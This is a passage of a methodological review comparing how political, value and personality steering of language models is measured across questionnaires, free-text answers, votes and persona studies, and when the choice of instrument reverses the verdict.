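Models moved further when steered right than when steered left, but they ended closer to the target when steered left. Bućan and colleagues attribute this to six of the seven models starting on the left and progressive side, which gave them further to go when steered right. An audit that reported only displacement would make models look easier to steer to the right.

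The starting point probably doesn't explain all of the asymmetry. On the government axis, which runs from authority at 0 to liberty at 100, the average unsteered score was about 56. The extreme authoritarian framing lowered it by 49.9 points, or 89% of the distance to 0, while the libertarian framing raised it by 29.3 points, or 67% of the distance to 100. These percentages correct for the starting point, but the last few points before an extreme may be harder to gain on one side than on the other.

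How well steering appears to work also depends on which axis is scored. Under the libertarian framing, models fell 27.3 points short of the target on the society axis but only about 15 points short on the government axis, which fits the framing's content better. Both figures come from the same answers to one questionnaire.

Displacement also counts movement in any direction, which is a weakness. With the extreme left framing, five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers than with the next milder version. For two of the five, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6, the total distance still grew because their society scores kept moving. A researcher who looked only at displacement would conclude that the stronger prompt worked better on these two models, even though it was less effective on the economic axis it was supposed to change.

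### The authoritarian left

Debevc and colleagues steered eight open Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, with five personas, one for each corner of the compass and one centrist. Some prompts were short labels and others described the persona's principles in several sentences. The researchers gave the test in 14 languages and varied the instructions, the order of the options and the wording of the persona. They calculated scores from the probabilities the model gave to the four answers.

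Larger models followed the personas well. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a persona, 6.94 with a laissez-faire persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. The detailed descriptions pushed larger models further toward the economic extremes than the short labels did, but made no difference to the small models. Changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is small next to the shifts from personas but could easily hide a modest shift.

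Because the average score can hide what changed, Debevc and colleagues counted how many of a model's answers leaned the expected way and how many were strong ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree"). When Gemma 3 27B took on the centrist persona, it mostly became milder rather than more balanced. On the economic items, strong answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%.

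The authoritarian-left persona gave the most puzzling result. Excluding the smallest model, which answered at chance throughout, the models gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic items, as requested, but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social items, where chance is 50%. Refusals don't explain the social result, since a search found them in only 0.04% of the written explanations for those items. In one explanation, Gemma 3 27B rejected the claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The test counts that answer as libertarian, but it seems reasonable for an authoritarian socialist to give it.

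On Bućan and colleagues' questionnaire, which has separate axes for authority and tradition, the same combination looks less like a failure. In a follow-up, they wrote prompts that named both an economic position and a position on government. Four of the seven models reached all four requested quadrants, including left-wing authority. With the authoritarian-left prompt, every model stayed on the progressive side of the society axis. If the Gemma and Qwen models responded similarly, the Political Compass Test would have averaged their support for a powerful state with their opposition to traditional hierarchies, leaving a social score near the middle. This is only a possible explanation, since the two studies used different models and prompts, but it shows how steering could appear to fail on one questionnaire and succeed on another.

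The follow-up raises the problem of discriminant validity again, because each model's society scores differed by 32 to 62 points across the four personas even though the prompts did not mention the society axis. The authoritarian-right prompt moved every model into the traditional half of that axis. The models may link economic conservatism, authority and tradition, or the questionnaire's items may mix them. Bućan and colleagues say separating these explanations would require a different instrument.

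### Do political personas change other tasks?

Debevc and colleagues also gave the models with personas two practical tasks. In one, the model decided whether each of 13,320 texts was hate speech against a particular group, with ten groups covered in all. The persona had a modest effect, contributing a standard deviation of at most 0.13 to the predicted probability of hate speech, which ranges from 0 to 1.

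In the other task, the model judged whether the sentiment toward the subject of a debate topic was positive or negative. There were only 30 topics. Compared with no persona, accuracy changed as follows:

| Personas | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Centrist | −2.6 |
| Authoritarian | −9.3 |
| Left | −9.9 |
| Right | −11.1 |
| Libertarian | −11.7 |

Every ideological persona made the models less accurate, perhaps because the models answered with the persona's opinion of the topic, so the steering did carry over to another task. But a drop in accuracy doesn't show which way a model was steered, and left-wing and right-wing personas lowered it by similar amounts. To confirm a shift on the compass with these tasks, the researchers would have to predict which answers each kind of persona should change. They present the results as a test of sensitivity, not as evidence that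 a position on the compass predicts errors.

### Steering vectors in five languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B by changing its activations. They used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts to find the attention heads, small components within each layer, that best distinguished the two. They then added the difference between the average liberal and conservative activations to the top 256 of these heads, a quarter of the model's total.

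In English, this moved the average Political Compass scores toward the intended side with all 11 wordings of the prompt. The same vectors, built from English text, also shifted the scores in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But in some languages the model gave many more unusable answers. These are the average numbers of refusals and irrelevant replies to the 62 propositions at the middle of three steering strengths:

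| Language | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

With liberal steering in Turkish, more than half the answers were unusable. The steered score is therefore based on fewer propositions than the unsteered one, and some of the apparent shift may depend on which propositions still got usable answers. Comparing the two versions only on propositions where both gave usable answers would remove this problem, but it would not explain why the steered model gave so many unusable ones.

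The vectors clearly have a political effect in English and Slovenian, where almost all the answers remained usable. However, the study uses only one instrument. Gurgurov and colleagues cite similar work by Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), who also changed attention heads and measured the result on a scale for American lawmakers. Both efforts succeeded, which is encouraging, but neither shows that the same steered model would shift on both scales.

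### Forced answers and written answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 the same political questionnaire propositions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. According to Gurgurov and colleagues' summary, the open-ended answers expressed more ideology and leaned further toward right-wing libertarianism, while the multiple-choice format often led to neutral answers or refusals. Neither model was steered, and both are now several generations old.

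Debevc and colleagues compared two answer formats in a newer study, though it is not a direct replication. In one format, they read the model's answer from the probabilities of the four options. In the other, the model first wrote a reply in its own words and then picked the option that matched it. Writing first moved the scores an average of 0.65 points left and 0.72 points toward libertarianism, but the confidence intervals for both include zero. When the Qwen models also reasoned step by step before replying, the differences from the direct format grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points in the same directions.

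The newer models thus moved left when they wrote first, whereas the older ones had moved right. The format may shift scores in different directions for different models, so researchers can't apply a standard correction. The newer result is also imprecise because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two formats, too few to show whether a persona produces the same shift in both.

The written format still ended with a forced choice. When a reply stated a clear position, the model's final option matched it in 95% of cases, so choosing an option seems to introduce few errors except in the smallest models. But about 29% of the explanations contained qualifying language, and a four-point scale has no option for "yes, but only under certain conditions". A steered model might add or drop such conditions without changing its option.

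### Votes, court cases and survey answers

Aldahoul and colleagues used instruments that differ much more from each other. They asked 43 models how they would vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, rule on 1,749 Supreme Court cases as judges, and answer 46 policy questions as voters. They then placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, judges and voters, though not every model produced enough usable answers for every comparison.

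The models were spread across the gap between the two parties when compared with legislators, but all of them were on the Democratic side when compared with voters, and some were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. The choice of comparison group partly explains this difference, because the same opinions can look moderate beside those of politicians and liberal beside those of the public.

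The reference group can't explain why individual models changed places in the rankings. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills but among the most liberal on the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. These two models were picked from the ends of a list, so they don't show how well the rankings agree overall. A correlation across all the models would be more informative. But someone who wanted the more conservative of the two would choose GLM 5 Turbo based on the bills and Phi 3.5 MoE based on the survey.

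The models were also less consistent on some instruments than on others. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer as 1 if it was conservative and −1 if it was liberal, then calculated the variance. If p is the share of conservative answers, the variance is

1 − (2p − 1)²

The variance of the answers is 0 when they are all on one side and 1 when they are evenly split. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers are on one side. Models averaged 0.60 on the survey, close to the 0.61 for strong partisans and below the 0.79 for the median voter.

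For bills and court cases, they coded whether the model sided with most Republicans or most Democrats, and the median variances were 0.66 and 0.99. They describe the models as essentially evenly split on both, which fits the court cases, where 0.99 corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45. But 0.66 corresponds to about 79 to 21, so the court cases are the real exception. The case descriptions rarely make clear which side is conservative, so a model could have consistent political leanings and still scatter its rulings, and the instrument might miss even a strong ideological shift.

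To test free text, Aldahoul and colleagues gave five models political questions that real users had put to ChatGPT. Three language models judged all the replies, including ChatGPT's original ones. In the 883 conversations with complete judgements, the judges rated every model's replies liberal more often than conservative. The gap between the liberal and conservative shares ranged from 6.3 percentage points for ChatGPT's original replies to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. The judges agreed only modestly (average Cohen's kappa of 0.38). The researchers say that the conversations match the survey in overall direction but not issue by issue.

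None of these comparisons involved steering a model toward an ideology. The study's only before-and-after measurement is of instruction tuning in three model families. On the 2022 survey, tuning moved Qwen 2.5 7B to the left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. On the 2024 edition, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6. The two editions agree on the direction of the shifts and their order by size, but they are very similar instruments, so this is closer to evidence of reliability than of convergent validity.

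The researchers did steer models in an experiment with 1,523 people, who discussed a policy proposal with a model for three minutes and then said whether they supported it. Telling the model to argue for one side increased its effect on people's answers by 10.6 percentage points compared with not steering it. The unsteered models had no detectable effect in these short conversations, even though the researchers had chosen them because they measured a strong leaning on the topic. The steered models' results show that people responded to the arguments, but telling a model to argue a case may not change how it votes on a bill.

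### Would a conservative model value tradition more?

Political and value instruments should agree to some extent if a model's ideology resembles a person's. According to *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023), greater emphasis on Schwartz's values of conformity, tradition, security and power would suggest a conservative shift, and greater emphasis on universalism, benevolence, self-direction and stimulation a liberal one. Testing this would require giving a politically steered model both a political and a value questionnaire, which Bućan, Debevc, Gurgurov and their colleagues did not do.

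Value Portrait, by Han and colleagues, partly addresses this question. They gave GPT-4o personas from various social groups, including groups with different political orientations, and compared the changes in its value scores with differences between people. The religion personas changed the scores roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. An atheist persona lowered the tradition score by 0.51 points, while Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and Protestant personas raised it by between 0.13 and 0.47. With the education personas, GPT-4o's scores followed no clear pattern, whereas the human participants' conformity, tradition and security scores fell steadily as education rose.

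A persona can therefore shift a value in a plausible direction for one social group but not for another, so researchers can't assume that a conservative persona will raise tradition and security scores.

The most useful test would steer one model separately toward the economic right, social authoritarianism and the authoritarian left, and give it both the PVQ and a political questionnaire each time. Social authoritarianism should raise conformity, tradition and security. Economic conservatism would probably raise power and achievement more. If both raised tradition equally, that would suggest that the mixing of economic and social conservatism comes at least partly from the model, not just from the political items. The authoritarian-left persona could settle whether Debevc and colleagues' steering failed. If conformity rose while tradition did not, the model would have adopted a part of the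 ideology that a single social axis can't show.

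## When does the choice of instrument reverse the verdict?

Most disagreements between instruments are about how far a model moved. Some are more serious, because a researcher using one instrument would conclude the opposite of a researcher using another. For a model steered toward benevolence, this can happen in three ways:

- One instrument shows a clear gain and the other doesn't, so a success becomes a failure.
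- The sign changes. The model might rate itself as more similar to kind people but recommend Jake's overtime more often.
- Two steering methods change places. A prompt might beat a vector on the PVQ, for example, while the vector beats the prompt in the dilemmas.

The weakest kind of reversal is when steering succeeds on one instrument and fails on another, because the verdicts depend on where researchers set the threshold for success. Suppose two instruments share a scale and show shifts of 0.6 and 0.3 points, each with a standard error of 0.2. The larger shift is three standard errors from zero and passes the usual significance test, while the smaller is 1.5 standard errors from zero and fails. But the difference between the shifts is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.28, so the two instruments may well agree.

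A change of sign or order is harder to dismiss, because converting PVQ points to percentages can't turn a loss into a gain or put the second-best method first. However, the result on each instrument has to be larger than noise. If a method leads by a wide margin on the PVQ and trails slightly in the dilemmas, its advantage has disappeared, but the order has not clearly reversed.

### The same portraits in two formats

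The best place to look for reversals is the work of Han and colleagues, who used the PVQ portraits with both the six-point scale and free-text answers scored from 0 to 10. Besides the full intrinsic and prompted vectors, they tested what was left of each vector after removing its overlap with the other. For a prompted vector p and an intrinsic vector i, the calculation is

prompted-only part = p − [(p · i) / (i · i)] × i

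If i is (1, 0) and p is (0.6, 0.8), the prompted-only part is (0, 0.8). Swapping the two vectors gives the intrinsic-only part. These are the average shifts over the ten target values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Language | Scale, intrinsic-only | Scale, prompted-only | Free text, intrinsic-only | Free text, prompted-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.23 | +1.31 | +0.57 | +0.52 |
| Chinese | +0.56 | +0.99 | +0.63 | +0.20 |
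| Spanish | +0.87 | +1.96 | +0.46 | +0.66 |
| French | +1.28 | +1.89 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| Korean | −0.58 | +1.96 | +0.26 | +0.57 |

In English, the prompted-only part leads by 1.08 points on the scale, about 22% of that scale's range, but trails by 0.05 points in free text, half a percent of the free-text range. If the model answered each of the 40 portraits once, raising about two answers by one point each would close the free-text gap. The prompted-only part therefore loses its large advantage in free text, but the verdict does not convincingly reverse.

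Chinese is a better candidate for a reversal. The prompted-only part leads by 0.43 points on the scale and trails by 0.43 in free text. The same comparison does not reverse in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the prompted-only part leads in both formats, in all five languages and at both steering strengths. The Chinese reversal may be specific to Qwen, or it may be noise. Neither the main results table nor the fuller one in the appendix gives standard errors or confidence intervals.

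The ranking of the full vectors also reverses between the scale and free text in two languages. The prompted vector is ahead on the scale in Chinese (1.49 against 1.37) and Korean (1.95 against 1.29), but the intrinsic vector is ahead in free text in both Chinese (0.85 against 0.80) and Korean (0.93 against 0.78). The free-text gaps are again small.

Only the Korean intrinsic-only part changes sign in the table. It falls by 0.58 on the scale, about 12% of the scale's range, and rises by 0.26 in free text, under 3% of the free-text range. The fall is probably large enough to matter, but the gain is less certain. Without the gain, the two formats would differ only in that steering backfired on the scale and did nothing in free text.

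### Larger changes of sign

The appendix has more striking cases, and they involve the full vectors. For each model and strength, there are ten comparisons between the formats, from two vectors and five languages:

| Model | Steering strength | Comparisons where the formats have opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 of 10 |
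| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 5 of 10 |

In 14 of these 15 cases, the rating fell while the free-text score rose. Random noise in both formats would probably have produced a more even mix.

The largest reversal is in Llama. At strength 4, the prompted vector lowered the Chinese rating by 1.71 points, about a third of the range, but raised the free-text score by 0.52. At strength 2, the same vector had raised both, the rating by 1.36 and the free-text score by 0.41. The stronger vector probably disrupted the model's use of the Chinese answer options, since a shift away from the target values would likely have lowered the free-text score too. The prompted-only part, which is shorter than the full vector, still raised the Chinese rating by 1.39 at strength 4.

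At strength 2, both full vectors and both of their separate parts lowered the smallest model's Korean ratings by between 1.38 and 1.61 points. Han and colleagues also steered by amplifying individual neurons associated with the values, and all three groups of neurons they tried lowered the Korean ratings by 1.40 to 1.59 points. All seven interventions were meant to raise a target value, but they lowered the ratings by almost the same amount. This looks like a problem with how the model answers the Korean questionnaire, and it probably has little to do with values.

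Researchers could check this by adding a random control vector of the same length and seeing whether the ratings fall by a similar amount. They could also report how often the steered model gave no valid answer or chose the same option for every portrait. Readers could then tell whether the lower ratings reflect a shift away from benevolence or a loss of the ability to answer the questionnaire.

Ratings and free-text scores occasionally moved in opposite directions in English too. At strength 4, the prompted vector lowered the smallest model's ratings by 0.30 but raised its free-text scores by 0.56. At strength 2, it raised the ratings by 0.65 and the free-text scores by 0.56.

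### Demographic personas

A different kind of reversal appears in Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, another version of their comparison between questionnaires and the probabilities that models give to prepared replies. They told seven models to answer as members of demographic groups, such as men or people aged 80 and over. Then they compared the changes in the models' value profiles with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two, which is negative when a model's values changed against the human pattern:

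| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Generation probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 and over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Below university level | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University level or above | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

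Eight personas and ten values give 80 changes. The PVQ-40 matched the human direction in 62, the PVQ-21 in 55 and the generation probabilities in 40, which is the number expected from guessing. Someone checking the right-wing persona with the PVQ-40 would report a success, but with the generation probabilities they would find the model moving away from right-wing people's values.

In the last column, the figures for opposite groups are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign (−0.59 and 0.62 for gender, −0.69 and 0.65 for politics, and −0.40 and 0.35 for education). This would happen if every persona changed the generation probabilities in roughly the same way. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so a single change that resembles the pattern for women must be the reverse of the pattern for men. The changes, which Song and colleagues describe as incoherent,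 could instead be a general effect of having any persona in the prompt. Subtracting the average change over all eight personas would test this, and might reveal a weaker human-like pattern.

The comparison also favours the questionnaires somewhat, because the European Social Survey measures people's values with a version of the PVQ. This can't be the whole explanation, because the PVQ-21 is closer to the survey's version than the PVQ-40 is, yet it matched the human pattern less well. The prepared replies are also related to people's questionnaire scores. When Song and colleagues held out a fifth of their human participants at a time, the held-out participants still felt closer to replies whose value tags fitted their own questionnaire profiles (p = 0.001).

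Even on the questionnaires, the personas succeeded only partly. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a change, and the models exaggerated the real differences between groups more than threefold. Relative to the spread of values within a profile, the personas moved the PVQ scores by about 0.7, while the real groups differed by 0.20. The personas also moved the generation probabilities by 0.37, but not in the direction of the human differences.

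The demographic persona didn't specify which values to raise, so the models had to apply what they had learned about how 80-year-olds differ from other people. A prompt that names and defines benevolence doesn't require this step. The result is good evidence that a change on a questionnaire need not carry over to replies, but it doesn't show that a benevolence prompt would fail in the same way.

### Extraversion in choices and in free text

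Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.3 70B toward personality traits. They had the model fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. Then they gave it the resulting self-descriptions and recorded its activations while it answered unrelated questions. For each trait, they fitted a linear regression to predict the characters' scores from these activations and used its weights as the steering vector.

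In the test of the extraversion vector, the model had to pick the five statements out of ten that suited it best. Half were extraverted, such as "I make friends easily", and half were introverted, such as "I don't talk a lot". As the strength of the vector increased, its best version moved the choices steadily from mostly introverted to mostly extraverted. However, five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire whose scores were used to build the vector.

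The same vectors had little visible effect on open-ended answers. The prompts asked for the primary colours, a reply to a dissatisfied customer or an account of a difficult decision. In the published answers about a decision, the model describes a job offer in another city when unsteered, and a disagreement with a boss or a quarrel with a friend when steered. The stories differ, but Frising and Balcells judged the answers by reading them and did not score them for any trait. They acknowledge that personality may be hard to see in such answers. The verdict may change from success to failure here, but nobody has measured the failure.

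The choice format may also have made the vector look stronger than it was. Suppose a model gives an introverted statement a probability of 52.5%, and steering lowers this to 47.5%. If the model always picks the more likely statement, its answer switches. A free-text answer might change by only a word or two. The reported results fit this account, since the choices changed in steps rather than gradually.

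Another possible reason is that the researchers added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Han and colleagues added theirs at every position in the text. A choice comes immediately after the prompt, but a story continues for hundreds of words without further steering. Adding the vector throughout the story would be an easy way to test this.

Changing the prompt also changed the verdict, even with the same instrument. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength, even when the vector should have made it introverted. A vector that works with an empty prompt may therefore have no effect in a product whose system prompt already gives the model a personality.

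### When naming a value appeared to do nothing

An earlier study seems to contradict nearly all the later work on value prompts. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave models the PVQ-21 with only two answers, "This person is like me" and "This person is not like me", and added a sentence such as "Answer according to the value of self-direction". The value that matched the portrait did not affect the answer more than the other values did, and they concluded that models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, could not be steered to Schwartz's values.

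By contrast, Han and colleagues raised PVQ scores with vectors, and Hyland, Newsham and Prince used personas to raise the score for every value they targeted. One difference is that Moore and colleagues' prompts gave only a value's name, while the later prompts described the value with a definition or trait words. The later studies also used rating scales with more than two options, which can show a small change in a model's answer.

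The scoring rule is probably just as important. Moore and colleagues measured influence as the increase in the probability of whichever answer the model preferred once they had named the value:

influence = p(answer with the value named) − p(same answer without it)

They then ranked the matching value's influence among those of the other values. This ranking could hide successful steering. In an invented example, a portrait describes someone creative, and the unsteered model answers "like me" with a probability of 95%. Naming self-direction in the prompt raises this to 99%, an influence of 4 points. Naming conformity lowers it to 40% and raises the probability of "not like me" from 5% to 60%, an influence of 55 points. Conformity therefore ranks above self-direction, although both prompts shifted the probabilities as Schwartz's theory predicts.

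We don't know whether this happened in the actual data, but it is likely wherever a model already agrees with a portrait. The study's result therefore doesn't show that value names have no effect. Moore and colleagues say that models may encode values in a way their method did not capture. Calculating the ordinary shift toward "like me" from the same answers would show how much of the contradiction comes from the ranking.

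### Which explanations fit?

Six explanations for reversals have come up so far, and none of them fits every case.

Item recognition best explains the results for demographic personas. A model that can identify the value a portrait measures can combine that information with a stereotype of the group, which is much harder with prepared replies whose values it can't identify. But recognition can't explain the reversals between ratings and free text, because both formats used the same portraits.

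Averaged over the five languages, Qwen2.5-7B's prompted-only part led by 23% of the range on the scale and by 0.4% in free text. The steering prompts could explain its strong result on the scale, because two of the five templates behind the prompted vectors resemble questionnaires. One gives a person a score of 6 for the value on a scale from 1 to 6, and another shows a question about the value with the answer "Strongly agree". However, the vectors compare replies that all came from prompted models, which should cancel much of the templates' direct effect. The explanation would also have to account for Llama, where the prompted-only part led in free text too. Rebuilding the vectors without the two templates would test this explanation.

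Ceilings can hide a gain or make two good methods look equal, but they can't turn a gain into a loss. They also don't explain the English result for the two parts. Both parts gained about half a point in free text, while the full vectors gained more than one, so on average the better part could still have scored higher. Ceilings matter most for Moore and colleagues' ranking, where they could have caused the matching value to rank below its opposites.

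Forced trade-offs apply to the extraversion test, because picking one statement means leaving out another, but not to the PVQ.

Tuning a vector on one instrument should improve its results on that instrument. The extraversion vector fits this pattern, since it did well on a test that reused items from its own questionnaire. Han and colleagues also tuned their vectors on PVQ ratings, but in nearly all of their sign reversals the ratings did worse than the free text. Tuning can't explain this directly, though it may have picked poor settings for the smallest model. In the two larger models, the chosen layers were all between 8 and 15. In the smallest, the best layer for benevolence was 4 for the intrinsic vector and 20 for the prompted one, and for self-direction it was 3 and 27. This spread suggests that the search was partly fitting noise.

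Judge noise is a good explanation for small differences in free text, such as the 0.05 points in English. The human checks tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge, whereas GPT-4o scored these answers, so the reliability of its scores is unknown. But the large falls in Chinese and Korean came from the ratings, which didn't use a judge. Judge noise also can't explain the results for the demographic personas, because they rely on generation probabilities, which don't need a judge.

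The largest reversals therefore need a seventh explanation, that steering damaged the model's ability to use one of the formats. This fits the way the results depended on strength in Llama, and the way the smallest model's Korean ratings fell by nearly identical amounts. Such damage is also the easiest cause to avoid, since the two formats agreed on the sign in all 20 comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B at strength 4 and Llama at strength 2.

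The fine-tuning experiments by Nie and colleagues add two cases where a broken answer format is a less likely cause: the conformity ratings that fell without the expected change in verdicts, and Llama's increased power-seeking in the game despite its lower power ratings. The following table sorts all of these cases by how well the evidence supports a reversal:

| Case | Apparent reversal | How well the evidence supports it |
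|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate parts in English | Better method changes | Poorly: a large lead became a tie |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate parts in Chinese | Better method changes | Moderately: similar gaps in both directions, but no error estimates and no sign of it in Llama |
| Qwen2.5-7B, intrinsic-only part in Korean | Sign changes | Moderately: the fall is fairly large, but the gain is small |
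| Llama, prompted vector in Chinese at strength 4 | Sign changes | Well, but it probably reflects excessive steering |
| Right-wing persona | Sign changes | Fairly well, but the persona is not a value target |
| Extraversion vector in free text | Success becomes failure | Poorly: nobody scored the free text |
| Value names and later value prompts | Failure becomes success | Poorly: the prompts and the scoring rule also changed |
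| Training against conformity | Sign changes | Well for a success that didn't carry over, less well for the sign, because the verdicts barely moved |
| Training Llama against power | Sign changes | Moderately: one model, and the two instruments define power differently |
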